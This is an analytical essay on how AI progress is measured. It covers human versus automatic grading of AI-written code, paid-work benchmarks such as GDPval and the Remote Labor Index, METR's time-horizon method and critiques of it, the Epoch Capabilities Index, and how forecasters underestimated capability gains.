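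Two test scores can also be correlated merely because both rise over time. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both grow with age, but shoe size doesn't measure vocabulary. Developers likewise train newer AI models with more computing power and better methods, so almost any two abilities will look correlated across several years of models. A fairer check compares models released at about the same time to see whether those that do better on one test also do better on another.

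Recent models differ more in their strengths than their total scores suggest. *HumanSightBench* (2026) describes a 2,876-question test of visual perception on which no model leads in every skill. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, has a higher overall score than Qwen 3.8 Max but is worse at colour perception. Counting accuracy ranged only from 4.6% to 27.5% even as overall accuracy improved, so a model's total score is a poor guide to how well it counts.

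A correlation among AI models also doesn't justify treating a model like a person with the same score. Lewis argues that the single scale works because language models resemble one another, just as intelligence tests work because human brains do. A person who can solve research-level maths problems can almost certainly count coffee mugs, but we infer that from experience with people.

Evidence from outside the benchmarks is more persuasive. In mathematics, AI has solved famous open problems as well as raising its scores, so the discoveries support the benchmark results. In other fields, high scores may show which model is best without showing that it is good enough for a job. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the group tried six models on real tasks from its own work in November 2026. None met its standard for employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models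 on its index.

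## The same work graded by software and by people

Most coding benchmarks run automatic tests on a solution and count it as correct if it passes. Human developers also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. Researchers can measure how much these things matter by having both the tests and developers grade the same AI-written code.

### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind with 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. The projects' developers had taken 20 minutes to four hours per task, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt the tasks, then ran the tests the developers had written for their own solutions. The agent never saw these tests. It passed all of a task's tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

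METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand and found that none could be merged into the project's main code without substantial extra work. The table shows how common each problem was.

| Problem | 11 solutions that failed the tests | 4 solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
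| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults of code quality | 64% | 50% |

One of the four passing solutions did not do its main job properly. The reviewers' other objections were to things the tests did not check. METR estimated that a developer would need another 26 minutes on average to finish a passing solution, about a third of the average time to write one from scratch. A solution that reviewers reject can therefore still save a lot of work, although METR calls these estimates very rough.

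Both projects are mature and have strict standards, so reviewers elsewhere might have accepted more of the work. METR also used a basic agent and thinks a stronger one might have done substantially better.

### Changes that maintainers would accept

METR's next study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), was larger and used maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project. Four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a project's code. The PRs covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each PR, and asked them to overlook missing tests.

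The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore counted a 68% approval rate as a score of 100%. If the maintainers approved 34% of a model's changes, for example, its adjusted score would be 50%.

On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' grades were 24 points below the automatic ones on average. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. The adjustment is uncertain because it uses only 47 human fixes, whose true approval rate could plausibly be 13 points higher or lower. But the maintainers' grades were well below the automatic ones in all three projects.

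The maintainers rejected changes that had passed mainly because the code quality was poor, the change damaged other parts of the program, or it failed to fix the original problem. Newer models tended to fail in less serious ways. Claude 4 Opus got only slightly more approvals than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures came from code quality alone. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly in code quality, while GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Claude models.

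Automatic tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many tests that did, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write such tests to check one particular change rather than every valid way of solving the problem. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests on 27 tasks and found a valid change for only one of those tasks. OpenAI had audited tasks that its model often failed, where faulty tests are more likely.

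METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of passing review. Each model had a single attempt, while human developers usually get comments and revise their work, and better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. But the maintainers' objections went beyond small blemishes. Even when METR counted every change the maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the models' scores were about half of their test scores.

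### A gap in level and a gap in growth

Critics could conclude from these studies that software grading overstates how much of the work AI can do at a given time, or that it overstates how fast AI is improving. Only the second conclusion would weaken the claim that AI improved faster than forecasters expected.

Forecasters usually see the current score before they predict the next one, so if software is too generous by the same amount at both dates, the error cancels out. Suppose software marks the invented maths test, on which forecasters expected a rise from 20% to 50%, and people then mark the same answers more strictly.

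| Grader | Starting score | Score two years later | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| People, with a constant gap | 5% | 65% | 60 points |
| People, with a growing gap | 5% | 35% | 30 points |

If people always grade 15 points lower than the software, AI has improved twice as much as the forecasters expected. If the gap between the two grades grows from 15 points to 45, the grades people give rise by exactly the 30 points the forecasters expected, and the extra improvement comes entirely from how the software grades.

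A constant gap does affect when AI becomes good enough for a particular job. If human grades rise by 20 points a year, for example, a 24-point gap means they reach any given level a little over a year after software grades do. Someone who treats software grades as a measure of usefulness will therefore expect useful systems too early, even if they are right about the pace of improvement.

METR's 2025 experiment used one model, so it is evidence only about level. The 2026 study is evidence about both claims, but it is much stronger on level. The maintainers' grades rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones, with a standard error of 5.5, which is not significant at the 5% threshold. When METR included only models that led the field at release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, one of the three projects,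 the maintainers' grades rose faster than the automatic ones, though that result was also noisy.

Without the adjustment for human work, the difference in growth is 15.5 points a year and clearly significant. But on that scale even the human fixes score only 68%, which makes any improvement in the maintainers' grades look smaller.

METR also converted both sets of grades into time horizons. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon at 50% success was about 50 minutes when graded by the automatic tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. METR could not tell from these data whether the two horizons were growing at different rates.

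The gap between the automatic score and the maintainers' score can widen in percentage points even when the automatic score doesn't overstate growth. Suppose maintainers always accept half of the changes that pass the tests. If the automatic score rises from 40% to 80%, the maintainers' score rises from 20% to 40%. Both scores double, and the gap between them grows from 20 points to 40.

Even if software-graded and human-graded scores on SWE-bench Verified were proven to grow at different rates, that would not excuse the forecasters, because their median forecast for the end of 2025 was already 7 points too high. They did much worse on MATH and FrontierMath, where most answers are either right or wrong, so a human marker would usually agree with the software. Human markers might still be stricter on FrontierMath if they read the working as well as the answer.

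### Mergeability as a benchmark

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around the standard that maintainers apply. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. They also wrote the marking criteria, some of which are "blockers", meaning that a maintainer would refuse a change that didn't meet them. A solution that fails any blocker gets zero, and any other solution gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

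In one task, a model has to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. This didn't change the program's output, so a test of the output would not have caught the mistake. But if a developer later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there. The task's author had classed this mistake as a blocker.

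People write FrontierCode's criteria, but software and AI models apply them. For example, software runs the tests that the model wrote on the original code and checks that they fail, which shows that they detect the problem. An AI judge assesses qualities such as readability. FrontierCode is therefore closer to human review than SWE-bench is, but its scores are not human grades.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version released in October, which has larger tasks from a wider range of projects and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the instructions mention only one place. The table compares the scores of four of the eight models Cognition lists for both versions.

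| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

Even Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the eight, earned less than half the available marks on version 2.0, which supports the critics' claim about level.

The table supports them less on growth. The harder version lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by about 9 points and Kimi K3's by more than 26. If older models resemble today's weaker ones, stricter standards would lower the early scores most and make progress look faster. This is only suggestive, because Cognition changed the tasks along with the standards and the models all date from about the same time.

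### Two tests of paid work

Two benchmarks from 2025 use the kind of work people are paid to do instead of exam-style questions. GDPval, from OpenAI, consists of tasks that experts devised for 44 occupations, such as preparing a price quote for a customer who wants medical equipment. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of projects that freelancers had already completed for clients. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares the two.

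| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 240 |
| Usual output | documents and spreadsheets | designs, 3D models, video and audio |
| Average time a professional needs | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

The RLI's first results, in October 2025, were even lower. The best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* presented this as a 97% failure rate and a corrective to excitement about AI. Readers of GDPval could get the opposite impression, since experts judged GPT-5.2 Pro's work at least as good as a professional's on 74% of the tasks.

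Human versus software grading can't explain this difference, because people grade both benchmarks. They compare the AI's work with a professional's, and the AI succeeds if its work is at least as good. The two sets of graders used similar rules, but the scores they produced were 70 points apart.

Much of the difference probably comes from the type of work. The RLI's creators chose projects whose results people could judge by looking or listening, and AI systems are generally weaker with images, video and sound than with text. Brand and Burnham also cite the RLI's longer projects as a reason, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models do no worse on RLI projects that took people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't yet transcribe music, which a skilled professional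 can do quickly.

Models also scored low in the first RLI tests because they had an hour for each project and little of the relevant software. These limits were only part of the problem, since Claude Opus 4.5 later had much more time and better software and still scored about 4%.

Neither benchmark captures a whole job. Both give the AI everything it needs at the start and don't let it ask the client questions. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to mean that people hand over more individual tasks to AI, not that AI replaces people entirely.

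OpenAI's 74% is from February, and Brand and Burnham thought Claude Opus 4.6 might already have beaten it in an official test. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* in July that the best RLI score had reached 16.1%, which the Center for AI Safety now gives as 15.8%. That is 38 of the 240 projects, up from six in October 2025. The new leader, Claude Fable 5, still fell short of the professional on about five projects in six. For example, its redesign of a client's engagement ring was much better than earlier models' but still looked unprofessional up close.

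### An AI judge that exaggerated progress

The RLI provides the best evidence that grading by software can overstate growth. Because human grading is expensive, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens the AI's files and the professional's, then decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers tuned the judge on four earlier models until its acceptance rate was close to the human graders' 3.3%, then tested it on two newer models.

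| Model | Human graders | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models together | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

Between the earlier models and Claude Opus 4.8, the human grade rose by 5 points and the judge's grade by about 16. Anyone relying on the judge would have thought progress was about three times as fast as it was.

The new models had become better at producing work that looked right. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom in 3D and produce realistic pictures of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model it delivered was crude and misshapen. A judge can catch this only by opening the 3D model in the right program and inspecting it, which today's AI systems often can't do.

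This is a problem for any benchmark that relies on AI judges, including parts of FrontierCode. It matters less for the benchmarks where forecasts were furthest off, because those have answer keys or fixed tests that mark an attractive but wrong answer as wrong. The judge also ranked the models almost correctly, but it misjudged how far ahead the new ones were.

### How fast the stricter scores have risen

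Defenders can reply that scores have also risen quickly when people do the grading. The best score on the RLI grew about sixfold in roughly eight months. That is a gain of about 2 units in log-odds, a scale that adjusts for how slowly percentage scores rise at first. By the time the LEAP panel began forecasting, FrontierMath's record had gained 2.4 units in roughly a year, so the RLI score has risen at least as fast.

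Some of the RLI's rise came from better equipment. By July, models had up to 24 hours for each project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised their drafts. Comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Fable 5 is a fairer measure of how much the models themselves improved, because the Center for AI Safety ran both with the new equipment. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* also reports both models' scores on FrontierCode and on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark that relies on automatic tests. The last column shows how much the odds of success grew.

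| Benchmark | Grader | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | automatic tests | 69.2% | 80.3% | 1.8 times |
| FrontierCode, 50 hardest tasks | software and AI judges, using maintainers' criteria | 13.4% | 29.3% | 2.7 times |
| Remote Labor Index | people | 8.3% | 15.8% | 2.1 times |

The odds grew least on SWE-Bench Pro, where they should have grown most if software grading greatly overstated progress. In percentage points, the RLI rose least, by 7.5 points compared with 11.1 on SWE-Bench Pro, but it also started lowest. The comparison covers only two models, on three benchmarks with different tasks, and Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per RLI project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8. The larger budget was meant to offset Fable 5's higher prices, but it may also have paid for some extra work.

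## How long a task AI can complete

A percentage score can't rise above 100%, and a 10-point gain on one test may reflect more improvement than a 10-point gain on another. METR, the evaluation group that had maintainers review AI-written code, tries to avoid both problems by measuring the tasks AI can complete by how long they take humans. The results are the main reply to critics who think benchmark gains mostly reflect better test-taking.

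### Timing people and testing models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take people at most 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people between a minute and about 30 hours. The other seven were research tasks from RE-Bench that take people about eight hours each.

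METR pays professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the AI, and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, currently six. Software marks the results, and reviewers check for cheating.

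METR then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula, in which p is the chance of success and t is the human time, here in minutes:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The left side is the log-odds of success. A higher α means a more capable model, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The table shows an invented model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.7.

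| Human time | log₂(t) | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2 | 2.8 | 94% |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 1.4 | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 8 | −1.4 | 20% |

This model's 50% horizon is 64 minutes and its 80% horizon is 16 minutes. If its successor has an α of 4.9 and the same β, both horizons double, to 128 and 32 minutes.

A horizon of 64 minutes refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the AI works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Stringing small jobs together doesn't lengthen the horizon. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them at once.

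### From an hour to a working week

In March 2025 the best models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, meaning they could complete about half of the tasks that take skilled people that long. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024.

In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, including 31 of at least eight hours, up from 14. The doubling time since 2019 stayed the same, but it fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. The new tasks changed METR's estimates for the same models. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

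The first five rows of the next table come from that release. The last row is a later estimate that Ajeya Cotra of METR reported in March 2026 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
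| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The rows are not perfectly comparable because METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in early March. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide because the test had few tasks hard enough for it.

METR published a larger revision on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

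A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year, compared with just over threefold if it doubles every seven months. But 3.6 months is about 110 days, longer than the 89-day doubling time METR calculated in January for models since 2024. The estimates therefore suggest that growth is faster than before 2023, but not that it keeps accelerating.

### What hours add to percentages

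It is easier to picture an AI going from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks than from 60% to 70% on a test, because a test score is hard to relate to anything outside the test. One of METR's one-hour tasks is to write a script that converts data from one format to another by working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to rewrite a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs up to 30 times faster.

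The mix of tasks also makes a single trick less useful, since a model that has learned to find security holes can't necessarily train a classifier. METR didn't pick tasks on the basis that current models failed at them. The makers of some other benchmarks do, and Kwa and colleagues point out that this biases comparisons with people.

The measure has no ceiling in principle, because researchers can always add longer tasks, but they struggle to add them fast enough. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR put at more than eight hours, though only four of them reliably. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April that the chart might soon be obsolete, and in May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The new tasks in November extended the range, but nobody can time many people on jobs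 that take a week or more. Even in January, METR had human timings for only five of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest.

The time horizon is still measured with a benchmark, which developers can target like any other. *How to game the METR plot* notes that HCAST's creators published a description of every task, and that only 14 tasks, mostly cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, covered an important part of the range of task lengths. A developer could buy or generate practice tasks on the same topics, which could make the horizon grow faster than the model's ability at other software work.

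### Disputed human times

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that no one can draw meaningful conclusions from METR's measurements. He objects mainly to the human times. METR recruited the people it timed on the HCAST tasks mainly through its employees' professional networks, and had only about three successful attempts per task. It paid them by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task, so most would have earned more by working slowly.

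METR's own checks add to these doubts. In recordings of tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on problems from METR's code as the staff who maintained it.

Witkin is right that METR's hours don't show how long an experienced employee would take. METR agrees that its times are probably too long for experts, and compares the people it timed to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project. If a maintainer needs only a tenth of the recorded time, a 40-hour horizon corresponds to four hours of that maintainer's work.

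But ignoring failed human attempts makes METR's horizons too short. A task that most people fail can look short because a few talented people finished it quickly. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for failures would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

An error that multiplies every human completion time by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. In its post about its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR estimates that a tenfold error would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by about two years. A tenfold change is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each, or a year at the recent pace.

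Witkin replies that the errors may not be uniform, because specialists might save more time on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose a specialist needs half the recorded time on one-hour tasks but only an eighth of it on 32-hour tasks. If a model's horizon rises from one hour to 32 hours in recorded time, it appears to have doubled five times. Measured by the specialist's time, it has risen from 30 minutes to four hours, which is three doublings. If the measured doubling time were 3.6 months, the true one would be six months.

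ErnestScribbler's reanalysis gives some evidence against an error of that size. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the growth rate.

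*BRIDGE* (2026) infers how long tasks take people from how well models do on them, and also finds exponential growth. It estimates a doubling time of about six months, which supports the exponential pattern more than it supports METR's recent pace. Agreement between the two methods would be stronger evidence if they used entirely separate models and tasks.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for the models. A model could therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the growth since GPT-4 look more impressive than it was. It doesn't affect the growth beyond 30 minutes, though nobody knows whether difficulty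 keeps rising regularly with human time for tasks that take weeks.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's time horizons. The conversion therefore affects the number of hours but not the steady rise.

### Leaks and tidy tasks

About a third of the tasks in the full HCAST collection have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 task families that METR used and found public solutions for 11 of them. Another 10 had public tasks but no public solutions. METR keeps most of the other tasks private.

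On other benchmarks, leaks seem to have raised leading models' scores by no more than about 8 points. If leaks raised the invented model's success rate on 64-minute tasks from 50% to 58%, its horizon would grow from 64 to about 88 minutes, which is less than two months of growth at the recent pace. A larger leak would distort a single estimate more, but leaks could produce growth year after year only if they helped each new generation of models more than the last.

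Witkin's objection that the tasks are unrealistic is harder to answer. Every task in the 2025 paper had to be one that could be scored automatically, and none involved working with other agents. Few had tight resource limits, severe penalties for a single mistake, or an environment that changed while the AI worked. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors like these. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks METR should have made that its headline result.

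METR replies that performance on the messier half of the tasks improved at a similar rate. The distinction between level and growth also matters for human review of code, which shortens the horizon considerably too. METR's comparison is fair, but it covers only models up to early 2025, and even the messier tasks had clear instructions and automatic marking. The trend also held on SWE-bench Verified, where the doubling time was even shorter, but that benchmark has some of the same limitations.

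METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, but the horizons differed greatly, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. In some fields the measure hardly works. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time was only weakly related to AI success on video tasks, and a similar finding by Mertens and colleagues for a wide range of paid work. An AI's time horizon means little if a three-hour task is no harder for it than a ten-minute one. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a related doubt, finding that extrapolated horizons are 33 to 41 times those OpenAI and Google report internally.

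### Success half the time

A 50% success rate is too low for much real work. The 80% horizon was about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon in METR's first paper and about a third as long in *BRIDGE*. In the formula, the ratio between the two horizons depends only on β, so they grow at the same rate as long as β stays constant. METR's measurements show similar trends for both. A critic who prefers the 80% figure can therefore argue that AI will become useful later, but not that it is improving more slowly.

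METR (2026) warns that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. The invented model's 98% horizon is only about 80 seconds, but that is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish horizons at such high success rates. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate. METR also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double how much work AI can take over, because an AI that fails less often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix.

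A model with a 50% success rate may consistently succeed at some tasks and consistently fail at others. On tasks close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result 83% of the time, while the standard formula implies about 60%. A user who knows which tasks a model can do may therefore be able to rely on it for many of them, even near its 50% horizon.

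In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that AI agents have the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human. On this model, an agent with a 50% time horizon, or half-life, of 64 minutes would succeed 80% of the time on 21-minute tasks and 25% of the time on tasks of a little over two hours. Later analyses found that success falls more slowly than this on long tasks, and Ord concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on.

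*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) disputes that conclusion. If each task has its own constant failure rate, and some tasks are much harder than others, the average success rate will also seem to fall more slowly over time. A curve fitted to many different tasks can't distinguish between these explanations, though repeated runs on the same task can help. A long horizon alone therefore doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail after the early part of a job.

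### Work that needs judgement

METR's November revision also covers work that software can't easily mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises a report in MIT Technology Review on two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

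METR nevertheless rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and models from a year earlier "clearly below" it. The newer models' rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design could meet the bar without being good enough for METR's staff to use. Either way, the models are much weaker at designing tests than their software horizons suggest, though they seem to have improved in the past year.

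These results support critics who say that a week-long software horizon doesn't mean AI can do a researcher's weekly work. They don't show that forecasters were right about the pace of improvement, because judgement, unlike software, hasn't been measured over a long period. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks that test judgement to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on them, but thinks researchers need to do much more to understand the gap.

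Developers also find it harder to train models for this kind of work, because a program can't grade the models' attempts. For example, it may take months to find out whether a model chose a good research direction. Some of the growth in the length of software tasks AI can complete may therefore come from advantages that software shares with mathematics but not with most office work.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

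The time horizon depends heavily on one organisation's tasks, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) begins with the problem that each benchmark is informative for only a short time. If two models both score 0% or both score 100%, the benchmark can't show which is better.

The ECI uses models tested on more than one benchmark to compare models that were tested on different ones. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test, a new model scores 50% on a hard one, and neither has been given the other's test. A third model scores 90% on the easy test and 10% on the hard one. If scores on both tests rise equally steeply with ability, the third model is 2.2 units of log-odds above the old model and 2.2 below the new one, so the new model is 4.4 above the old one.

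Benchmarks differ in how steeply scores rise with ability, so the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates this steepness as well as each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability. It estimates all three together from many overlapping sets of results, so a leak on one benchmark has less effect on a model's score. The ECI can also cover models that METR has not tested. In May 2026, for example, METR had published no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

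A point on the ECI has no meaning outside the index, as Nguyen and Fithian note. An eight-hour horizon refers to something people can recognise, even if METR has measured it badly. But the ECI is better for comparing models from different years and for checking whether a change in METR's trend also appears elsewhere.

Progress does seem to have sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examines the ECI, METR's 50% horizon, a combined mathematics index and one other measure, and finds that three of the four accelerated. This agreement makes it less likely that METR's choice of tasks alone produced the faster growth. It is weaker evidence that AI in general improved faster, because the gains were mostly in coding and mathematics, and newer benchmarks may also be steeper than older ones.

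### Forecasts of the horizon

Anyone who relied on METR's original trend would have underestimated progress. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from 50 minutes in March 2025, it would have been about six hours by November 2026, rather than a working week. Kwa and colleagues calculated that it would reach a month of work, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. If it is now 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 167 hours in mid-2027. They had warned that the growth rate might change, so their calculation was an extrapolation more than a firm prediction.

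Cotra put more thought into the forecast of 14 January 2026. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours instead because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

The estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 came out the next month. On 5 March Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by December, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours if anyone could measure it. Because the 12-hour figure had a wide interval, Cotra also relied on the fact that AI agents had built a web browser and a C compiler, well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months.

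Cotra also questioned what the measure means for such long projects. A one-hour task such as debugging a program is hard to divide because one person has to keep the whole problem in mind, but a month-long project usually splits into pieces that several people can do at once. If most long projects are bundles of shorter ones, an AI that can do 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of almost any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

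Forecasters on the LEAP panel also underestimated progress. The 80% horizon reached three hours in April, about eight months before most of them expected. If it doubles every 3.6 months from then on, it will reach about 14 hours by the end of the year. The panel's forecast would then be off by less than a year in timing but by a factor of more than four in task length, so the size of the error depends heavily on which measure is used.

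Some people expected faster progress than occurred. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then. METR's estimate at the time for GPT-5, the newest leading model, was a little over two hours. Growth in 2025 was about 50% faster than the historical rate, but there was no sudden jump.

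These forecasts are stronger evidence that people underestimated AI capability, at least in software, than a wrong forecast of an exam score. A horizon doesn't rise sharply just because a model has reached the steep middle of a percentage scale, and Cotra said the mistake was about capability. But the November result suggests that the March correction may have gone too far. If a working week means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, the result is at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and less than half of what Cotra expected in March.

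## Experiments on people using AI

A time horizon measures what an AI agent can do alone, but many people who use AI at work do part of the job themselves. Researchers can measure how much AI helps them with a randomised trial, in which chance decides who may use AI or which tasks they may use it on. With enough people or tasks, the two groups will be alike in almost everything except AI use, so a difference in their results too large to be luck is probably the effect of AI.

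A trial of people using AI measures the person and the tool together. People can get less out of a system than it can do if they ask for the wrong thing or miss a bad answer, and more if they correct its mistakes. Each trial also covers only one kind of work, and takes so long to run and write up that newer models are usually out before the results are. Trials are still the most direct check on whether high benchmark scores turn into useful help, and in two of them forecasters expected too much of AI.

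### Experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 software developers in the first half of 2025. The developers worked on large open-source projects, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, to which they had contributed for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. It paid the developers $150 an hour.

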